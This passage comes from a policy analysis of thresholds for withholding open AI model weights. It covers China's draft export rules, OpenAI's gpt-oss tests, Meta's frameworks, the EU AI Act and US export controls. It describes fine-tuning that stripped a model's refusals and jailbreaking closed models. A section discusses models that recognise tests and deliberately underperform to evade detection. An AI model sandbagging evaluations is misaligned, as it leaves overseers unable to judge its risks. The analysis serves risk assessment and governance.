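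Colville asks whether automatic licensing would be extra paperwork or a new way to control open models. That depends on whether officials could refuse or delay a licence, which the Ministry hasn't explained. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a claim from an account run by the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. That suggests the interim system is not blocking releases. But the account represents a government that wants the rules to look harmless, and registration is a lighter procedure than licensing.

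### What the government might do next

Cheung and Wang argued in August that the government was moving towards tiered governance, in which basic models could be released freely, frontier models would need a security review and the most sensitive models could only be used domestically. The October draft partly supports their view, because it has both a restricted and a banned category. But its middle tier is much weaker than Chen's proposal, because companies that publish their weights would get an automatic licence instead of a security assessment.

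Webster, also writing before the draft, thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thought a more plausible trigger would be a cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen. Even then, officials might require better safeguards or filtered training data instead of closed weights.

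Webster also reports hearing from several Chinese experts that if American models are about six months ahead, Americans will probably meet the worst surprises first, and China will have time to stop its own releases. The government could then go without a limit until it saw a need for one. This plan could fail if an American company didn't disclose what went wrong, or if Chinese developers had already published a model with the same flaw. It would also stop working if China took the lead.

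The Strategist expects some models to close while others stay open, partly because companies have their own reasons for either choice. ByteDance keeps its flagship image and video models private. According to technicians, Moonshot's research team favoured openness, while its marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models. A statement from the conference where Xi spoke called on governments to respect such choices. A strong Chinese model that stays closed is therefore weak evidence of a government limit.

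The draft's critics abroad worry more about losing access. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. CNAS returned to the subject after the draft and asked what it meant for other countries' AI sovereignty, their ability to run AI without depending on a foreign power. Those countries risk not getting the next version of these models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off access, even though it isn't doing so now.

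A limit that is too loose would hurt other countries in a different way. CNAS warns that if officials set the threshold badly, a dangerous model can pass and spread worldwide. Foreign governments that depend on Chinese models thus have reasons to fear both a strict rule and a lax one, but they have no vote on either.

### A threshold set by a state

A legal limit would solve the free-rider problem among Chinese developers. Moonshot and Alibaba already have models above the proposed parameter threshold, and neither could opt out as they could from a voluntary agreement.

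A company might not escape the limit by moving abroad either. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. The draft would put such transfers of ownership under export control. The limit would still not bind American or French developers.

The purpose of such a limit would be harder to determine. The catalogue has mainly protected industries in which China is strong, such as rare earth and battery material processing, and the October draft lists AI models alongside solar cells. ChinaTalk groups the rules on frontier models with those that mainly protect intellectual property, although Xi treats such protection as part of national security. The Commerce Ministry cites preventing misuse as a reason to control AI, but that reason fits the entries on malicious code much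 better than the parameter count.

A government with several aims can move a threshold for any of them. It might tighten the limit during a trade dispute, even if no model had become more dangerous, or relax it to win customers abroad. The Ministry has already promised members of the new Shanghai organisation easier technology exports for capacity-building and shared projects. Favouring members in this way can work for private transfers but not for published weights, which anyone can download.

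A Chinese limit that keeps the strongest models from foreigners could also leave the state free to use them in its own army and ministries. Other governments might then see the limit as a strategic move and have little reason to match it. Developers could avoid some of this suspicion by pledging to follow a threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities, but they would lack the state's power to make Moonshot comply.

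## OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's framework: withholding weights by tested danger

OpenAI and Meta have both used tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether to publish a model's weights. In principle such a test sets a fixed threshold, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon stays private however it ranks against other models. But OpenAI also compared its model with those that other developers had already published, and Meta's definitions allowed the same comparison, so the threshold can still move somewhat as others publish new models.

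### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a danger level called High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model.

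According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss by modifying it as an attacker might. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which tells us little about what a modified version would do. The OpenAI team assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They made a version that almost never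 refused requests and did about as well as the original on a general science benchmark. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all of these versions private.

The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written procedures, the stages of a biological attack, and failed experiments. For the failed experiments, the team built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists with doctorates had used themselves and that were not available online. The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, and five simulated networks that require a longer chain of steps.

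OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, using a version without refusals for biology. This version approximated what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces. In biology, OpenAI also compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

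| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on the others | About level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag problems | Behind | Not compared |
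| Simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The extra training improved the model's biology results considerably, mainly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using the web. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity the training made little difference. The model mostly failed through ordinary mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

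OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, some open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore judged the added risk small, which contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison with open models favored the case against release, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same dangerous training and so understated what attackers could already do with them. But gpt-oss beat its open competitors on the new troubleshooting test even before modification. That test covers mainly hands-on steps that people rarely write down, so a lead there may matter more than a few points on a test of textbook knowledge.

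The result also depends on the models available in 2025. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating the closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but it judged all its models well below High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to that model's system card. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the level above High, again in cybersecurity. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring in 2025, when o3 was close to the best model anyone could use, but it isn't evidence about the safety of an open model built to compete with the systems of late 2026.

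### The risk that a release adds

The comparison with other open models rests on the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) measures this risk against closed models or older technologies such as web search. The paper reviews research on disinformation, biosecurity, cybersecurity, scams and fake intimate images, and finds that most past studies did not assess marginal risk clearly.

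*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises six recommended steps for assessing the risk of open models. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. OpenAI's tests mainly supply evidence of added ability and do not measure how well hospitals or network operators could cope with it.

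How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. Web search changes slowly, but the best open model keeps improving, so using open models as the baseline turns a fixed threshold into a relative one, much like DeepSeek's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices could complete some dangerous laboratory task without AI, 20% with the best open model, and 28% with a new model. The new model's developer has promised not to publish a model that adds more than 10 percentage points. The new model adds 23 points compared with no AI, which would keep it private, but only 8 compared with the best open model, which would allow the developer to publish it. If the best open model is the baseline, later models at 37% and 46% can be published too, because each adds 9 points to the previous one. Nearly half of novices could then complete the task, even though no developer broke the promise.

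The definition of High could drift in the same way, because it is based on the help a model gives novices beyond what they would otherwise have. If that baseline includes other companies' open models, a new model can be very dangerous and still give little additional help.

Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because otherwise a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical without any single large jump. OpenAI did not have to choose between the two in 2025, since gpt-oss stayed below High and added little to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues do not say which should take priority in the difficult case, where a model reaches High after a rival has published one just as dangerous.

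### Meta's three risk levels

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to a catastrophe, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. It sorts models into levels by how much they would help someone carry out one of these scenarios, and sets a release rule for each level (Meta, 2025).

| Level | Condition | Rule |
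|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards a threat scenario | Release |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Do not release; limit access to a core research team and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release | Stop development; limit access to a few experts |

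A company that normally published its weights had thus written down a level at which it would keep them private. The levels were less fixed than they looked, because several definitions let other developers' models affect the outcome.

Meta's framework covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a Meta model somewhat behind the frontier fell outside it, however dangerous it was. To count, a catastrophe also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and resources. Once a rival's model could help someone cause it, Meta could have counted that model among the existing tools.

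In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy criticised the phrase "uniquely enable" for narrowing the thresholds. Taken literally, the phrase excludes any model if a second one could enable the same attack. The criticism applies mainly to the critical level, because significant help was enough to bar release at the high level. But Meta acknowledged that the science of testing could not yet measure such help definitively, and senior managers made the final assessment.

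Meta replaced this document on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is stricter about which models count as dangerous. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, whether or not another model could do the same. Meta added loss of control to the risks it assesses. The framework also covers a model that trails the frontier if it is as capable as one Meta has already found dangerous without protections. An outcome is now "net new" if people could not achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so the baseline no longer includes rivals' chatbots.

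This last change largely prevents a fixed threshold from becoming a relative one, but perhaps not entirely. Meta also uses experiments that compare people who have the new model with a control group that can use existing AI models. If the staff who run these experiments base their danger threshold on the difference between the groups, it will still rise as other models improve.

Meta softened its rule at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and at the critical level from stopping development to continuing with safeguards. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 version already allowed Meta to bring a model's risk down to moderate. Under both versions, the outcome depends on which protections Meta accepts as sufficient.

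Meta says that when it plans an open release, it considers attackers who can train the model further. Its example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a benchmark, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta may demand more in riskier cases. Even a much higher score would mean little for an open model, since OpenAI brought refusals to nearly zero with some additional training. Meta can publish the weights of many high-level models if it relies on refusal scores, but hardly any if it applies its description of attackers strictly.

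### From a closed Muse Spark to an open one

Meta's releases since then show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the company is applying such a rule. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*. On 8 April 2026, the day after the new framework, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break from the company's open Llama models, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the weights.

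In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a computer with one graphics card. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its more powerful model, within weeks. In an essay published alongside the release, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he also complained of American restrictions that benefited "foreign labs".

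On 15 October Meta published an open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had received additional safety training and had met the release thresholds of the company's framework, now called the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", its third name in twenty months.

Meta therefore withheld the weights of one Muse Spark model on safety grounds and published those of another six months later. This could be a tiered rule working as intended, with Meta finding a danger, reducing it, testing again and releasing the model. It could also reflect a change in the threshold or in business strategy, which Zuckerberg's essay suggests was changing at the time. In its October announcement, Meta does not say which danger kept the April model closed or what removed it. It gives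 no scores for the danger tests, refers readers to a model card for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report "soon", although the weights were already public.

### Who checks the tests

Critics of company thresholds can cite this history, in which the same company chooses the scenarios, designs and runs the tests, judges the results and rewrites the policy. Under the April 2026 framework, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model. If the baseline can also rise with other developers' releases, a company that promises to withhold dangerous weights may never have to withhold any.

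Companies can reasonably reply to part of this that tests of AI models are new and many are poor, so a company that could not revise its tests would keep using bad ones. Meta publishes a log of its changes, and some of the 2026 changes made the rules stricter. OpenAI explained its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them, and SecureBio worked with it on some of the tests.

This is a better argument for revising the tests than for revising the rule about what happens when a model fails them. To prevent a bad release, an outside evaluator would also need access to the model beforehand and enough authority for a bad result to affect the decision. Zuckerberg moved some way towards this in August, when his letter gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). That could stop managers from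 loosening the criteria just before a launch. Meta's October announcement does not mention the board, so we can't tell from it whether the board's new authority affected the decision.

### Capability that a model gains after release

Even an honest and independent test measures a model at one moment, with the tools the testers have. Once the weights are published, people can work on them for years. They may connect the model to better software, train it on new data, or have it work with other models, and so push it past the danger threshold.

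Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Their cybersecurity training included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers have got better results from systems in which one agent tracks the work and delegates parts of it to others. An attacker might also restore some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI filtered out of the training data.

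Wallace and colleagues found some evidence on that last point. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The cut therefore weakened gpt-oss very little, and the researchers suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by adding such data back. The result also suggests that light filtering is a weak defence.

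Giving a model more attempts is a simpler way to get more out of it. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries at each professional capture-the-flag problem for a 75% chance of solving it. That many failures would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but someone using a private computer to search open-source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times unnoticed.

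Meta's April framework allows ten attempts at each problem in its opening test. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the simple problems in every category, Meta rates its cyberattack risk moderate or lower without testing it on realistic networks. OpenAI and Meta use different problems, so their numbers are not comparable. But an attacker working offline has no reason to stop at ten attempts, and a developer that plans to publish the weights should probably allow more in its tests.

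In other respects Meta's plan for open releases is demanding. Meta commits to training the model in the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did, and to giving it suitable tools and generous computing time. It may also test whether an attacker could divide a task among several models. This is a harder test than DeepSeek's policy requires, but it still relies on the methods available when the test is run. Attackers can apply training techniques invented in 2026 to a model OpenAI published in 2025, but OpenAI could not have used those techniques in its tests before release.

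Developers can allow for this by also withholding models that come close to the danger threshold. They have to judge how close is too close, and the measurements don't help much. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide, about as wide as the gaps between the models it was comparing.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might deliberately underperform, and the developer would then rate it as safer than it is. Meta treats this as a loss-of-control risk in its own right, because a developer cannot judge a model's other risks without reliable tests.

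Fine-tuning a model on dangerous tasks offers some protection against it hiding its abilities, since the training rewards it for showing them. Such fine-tuning is less useful for testing tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, because training a model to misbehave shows that it can, but not whether it would without that training.

Meta tries to limit the problem by keeping some tests away from the teams that train its models, so that the models do not learn to pass them. It also checks whether a model can deliberately change its scores when testers set up a situation that encourages it to. If a model can, Meta looks for the more serious ability to recognise tests, adjust its behaviour to look compliant and escape detection. If Meta cannot rule out this ability with reasonable confidence, it treats the model as having it and carries out further analysis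 before deciding on the risk level.

The April framework also covers any model Meta trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever its test results, so such a model cannot avoid coverage by deliberately underperforming.

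## The European Union's compute threshold and its exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act uses a count of training operations as its starting point, while Meta uses one as a backstop for its danger tests. The Act exempts freely published models from several duties but withdraws the exemption from any model that poses "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer whose model crosses that threshold can still publish the weights but must meet additional duties before and after doing so.

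### What open models escape

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough lower limit for them. According to its *General FAQ*, training a model with a billion parameters takes about that much compute. The exemption therefore matters mainly for models between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The Commission's *Article 53* sets out developers' basic duties and the conditions for exemption from some of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The FAQ adds that the developer may not charge for the model. An open-weight model whose licence forbids some uses would probably not qualify, even if anyone can download it.

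| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
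| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

An exempt developer mostly saves paperwork. The last row is the one that concerns danger, and being open makes no difference to it.

### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

The Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The FAQ explains "high impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is only evidence for the first condition. The Act therefore has a relative capability threshold, and uses a fixed compute threshold as a proxy until somebody shows that a model meets one but not the other.

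A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or learning that it will. Developers can give early notice because they must allocate computing resources well before training ends, according to *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The most obvious argument is that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer can't delay them by filing a weak argument.

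The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

These two routes correct opposite errors, but designation works less well for open weights. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has good reason to say so promptly. The Commission may learn that the threshold missed a dangerous model only after its release, when designation can't bring the weights back.

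Developers can also argue for an exception more easily as the best models improve. A model that would have been among the world's best in 2024 may be well behind in 2026, and its developer can truthfully say so, even though the model can do as much harm as before. As with DeepSeek's tiers, the rule can become looser because other companies have made progress.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act describes the extra duties only in general terms. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which sets out one way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate.

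The part on systemic risk, reproduced as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's release policy has almost the same list. For each risk, the signatory must define capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how it decides which risks are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model gains abilities later, tests underestimate what it can do, or people get around its safeguards.

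Signatories to the Code promise to put a model on the market only if they find its risks acceptable. This is the closest the European system comes to a release threshold, and each company sets its own level of acceptable risk. The Code is stricter than a pure company policy in one respect, because signatories must justify that level to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules.

The Code has no separate limit for open weights, but some of its requirements are harder to meet for a model that anyone can modify. Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. This would be difficult for a developer that relies on trained refusals, since OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. The Code suggests several safeguards, including keeping the weights private at first and widening access in stages.

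Signatories must also monitor how people use their models after release. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that this is hard for open weights and puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release. If a signatory later finds the risks unacceptable, the Code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, but none of these affects copies on private computers.

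The reporting deadlines are another problem. A signatory must send the AI Office a full report by the time it puts the model on the market, but it can have up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. If officials spot a mistake three weeks later, they can still press the company to add filters to a hosted model or suspend access to it, but if the weights have been published, the report would mainly help them judge the company's next release.

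### Relief for models similar to safe ones

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already found safe. The developer need not give outside researchers free access to study the risk in question after release, and if the comparison holds for all risks, it can skip the six-monthly report updates. It can also skip publishing a summary of its safety report. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online wiki article, the comparison is based partly on benchmark results, and a model that passes does not need the independent evaluation that the Code otherwise requires before release.

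This saves companies from repeating expensive tests on models that barely differ. The standard is also less likely to slip over time than in DeepSeek's lowest tier. The reference model must have been judged safe, so a rival's careless release doesn't automatically lower the standard.

The comparison is weaker when the reference model is closed and the new one is open, because the two can have the same scores even though only the closed model has filters and a host that can cut off attackers. A signatory that claims the relief for an open release should therefore compare the models as attackers could use them, with the new model's refusals removed.

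Another clause does depend directly on what rivals publish. Signatories must protect a model against theft and leaks unless it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the clause doesn't specify which capabilities count, so a model that is weaker overall but better at biology could be exempt. A new open release can also immediately end the duty for every model it surpasses. The clause covers only security, so developers must still assess the other risks of their exempt models.

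### Mistral, the Chinese developers and enforcement

Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Mistral had committed to the Code. At the time, its public safety framework covered only input filtering and included no tests for dangerous capabilities. The Code requires more than this for any model that poses systemic risk. Mistral may not stay below the threshold, since Kumar and Manning name it among the newcomers training models at the largest scales.

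No Chinese developer was among the Code's first signatories in August 2025, but the Act still covers any company that makes a model available in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission's view is that offering a model for download counts as making it available. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a smaller model under a free licence has to provide only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, are over the threshold. Their developers would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative and assess the risks, or persuade the Commission that their models lag too far behind the most advanced ones for these duties to apply.

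The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models already on the market when the duties took effect, including DeepSeek's original R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Two days before enforcement began, the Commission published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which invites companies that build on a model to report its developer for breaking the rules. These companies may notice missing documentation but are less likely to know whether the developer tested for biological risk.

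There is still little public evidence of how the Commission is using its new powers, and none of it establishes what would happen to a developer that published dangerous weights. A fine is a serious threat to Mistral, which has its headquarters, staff and many customers in Europe. But a Chinese developer with few European customers could leave the European market without paying, and Europeans could still get its weights.

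The Act also covers few of the people who modify open models. The Commission treats someone who fine-tunes a model as its new provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, and training a model to stop refusing requests takes far less. The limit spares thousands of harmless projects from regulation, but it leaves the original developer as the only company required to consider what a modified version could do.

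### Is compute a good measure?

A threshold such as 10<sup>25</sup> operations is easy to state, and developers can plan around it because they know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start. Counting operations also leaves a company less room to get a convenient result by testing its own model half-heartedly. Compute correlates with capability, since larger training runs have generally produced stronger models.

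Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a first filter. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler, who argue that a compute threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look. The Act uses its threshold this way, since crossing it leads to tests and possibly to an exception. A pledge to withhold every model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would rely much more heavily on the number, and errors would have worse consequences.

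Better training methods are the main source of error. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that took 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024 could then be matched with 10<sup>25</sup> in 2025 and about 3×10<sup>24</sup> in 2026. The 2024 model would be well over the threshold and the 2026 model well under it, although both could do the same things.

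Distillation has a similar effect, because a model trained in a small run can get its abilities from a model that another company trained in a much larger run. This matters especially for laboratories behind the frontier, which have stronger models to distill.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when allowed more steps. Two models with the same training compute may therefore perform very differently in use.

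Recital 111 of the Act calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so without a new Act. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above some level of danger, because developers now need less compute to reach the same ability. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, larger training runs are a reason to raise it. The Act's definition of systemic risk fits the second aim, which the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also favour. They wrote the chapter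 assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon catch far more than the most advanced models. They suggested updating the number, creating a quick and reliable way to contest it, and looking at thresholds based on capability.

### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning tried to estimate how fast the number of covered models will grow. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest typically received about 90% of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

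| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, total to date | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, total to date | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The first two rows count all models released so far, while the third counts only one year's releases. The median forecast for 2028 alone is about 48 new models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about 34 above 10<sup>26</sup>. Raising the EU's threshold tenfold would therefore keep the number of models the regulator must oversee low for only a few years. An American export rule of January 2025 used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

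The forecast's data come from a list of notable models that omits many smaller ones, so its medians are probably too low. It also counts models that nobody offers in Europe, which has the opposite effect. Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023 and found that every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This check provides limited support because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some of the intervals were very wide. For 2021, for example, the interval for models within a factor of ten of the largest ran from 5 to 34.

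The steady count under the relative threshold also depends largely on the assumption that compute will stay divided among large and small models roughly as before. If many companies train at nearly the same scale, more models will exceed the threshold. This could happen if the largest developers reach a limit on money or electrical power and others catch up.

Even if the forecast is right, a stable count mainly makes the regulator's work predictable. Kumar and Manning point out that the better choice depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Once the largest run anywhere exceeds 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a relative threshold set at a tenth of that run does not cover a model trained with 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the size of the largest Chinese runs. The strongest open-weight models could then fall below the threshold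 because closed developers had scaled up, even if the open models were more capable than ever.

### American states add a revenue test

Some American states also take a developer's revenue into account. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also use revenue to spare small developers. The EU's Code makes a smaller allowance, letting small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their safety reports.

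A revenue test is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. For a hosted model, it may also be some guide to risk, because a company with little revenue usually has few paying users. It indicates almost nothing about the risk of an open-weight model, which can reach millions of people without earning its developer any money.

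## American export controls: supercomputers in the 1990s, model weights in 2025

American states regulate AI developers, while the federal government can also control exports. The federal government has twice set an export threshold that exempted whatever was already widely available. From the early 1990s it required licences for computers above a stated speed, and in January 2025 it issued a rule for the weights of the strongest closed AI models. The speed threshold rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years. The government abandoned the weights rule two days before companies had to comply, so its threshold never changed, but the rule described how it would have.

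### Measuring a supercomputer

Supercomputers forecast the weather, but they also help governments design nuclear weapons and break codes. The United States and Japan, then the main manufacturers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. At first the controls covered a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a general measure of speed, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

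Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware alone, mainly how many calculations its processors could perform each second and the length of the numbers they handled. The measure worked for any machine. It resembles the training compute that regulators now count for AI models, although MTOPS is a speed rather than a total number of calculations.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Companies could export to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, without a licence. For Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and much of Asia, they needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had lower limits, especially for military buyers. The department essentially banned exports to Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

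The table shows the level above which a company needed a licence. From 1996 onwards, it uses the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's research service, and from two reports by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

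| Announced or adopted | Licence needed above | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | 195 MTOPS | The two governments adopt a common definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | None |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Country tiers begin; the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 is 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The military limit rises to 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | None for the military limit until August |
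| August 2000 | 28,000 | Military and civilian buyers now have the same limit |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 2 merges into Tier 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | None |

Five of the increases came within thirty months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gives "rapid technological advances in computing capability" as the reason for one of them. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule.

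### A floor and a ceiling

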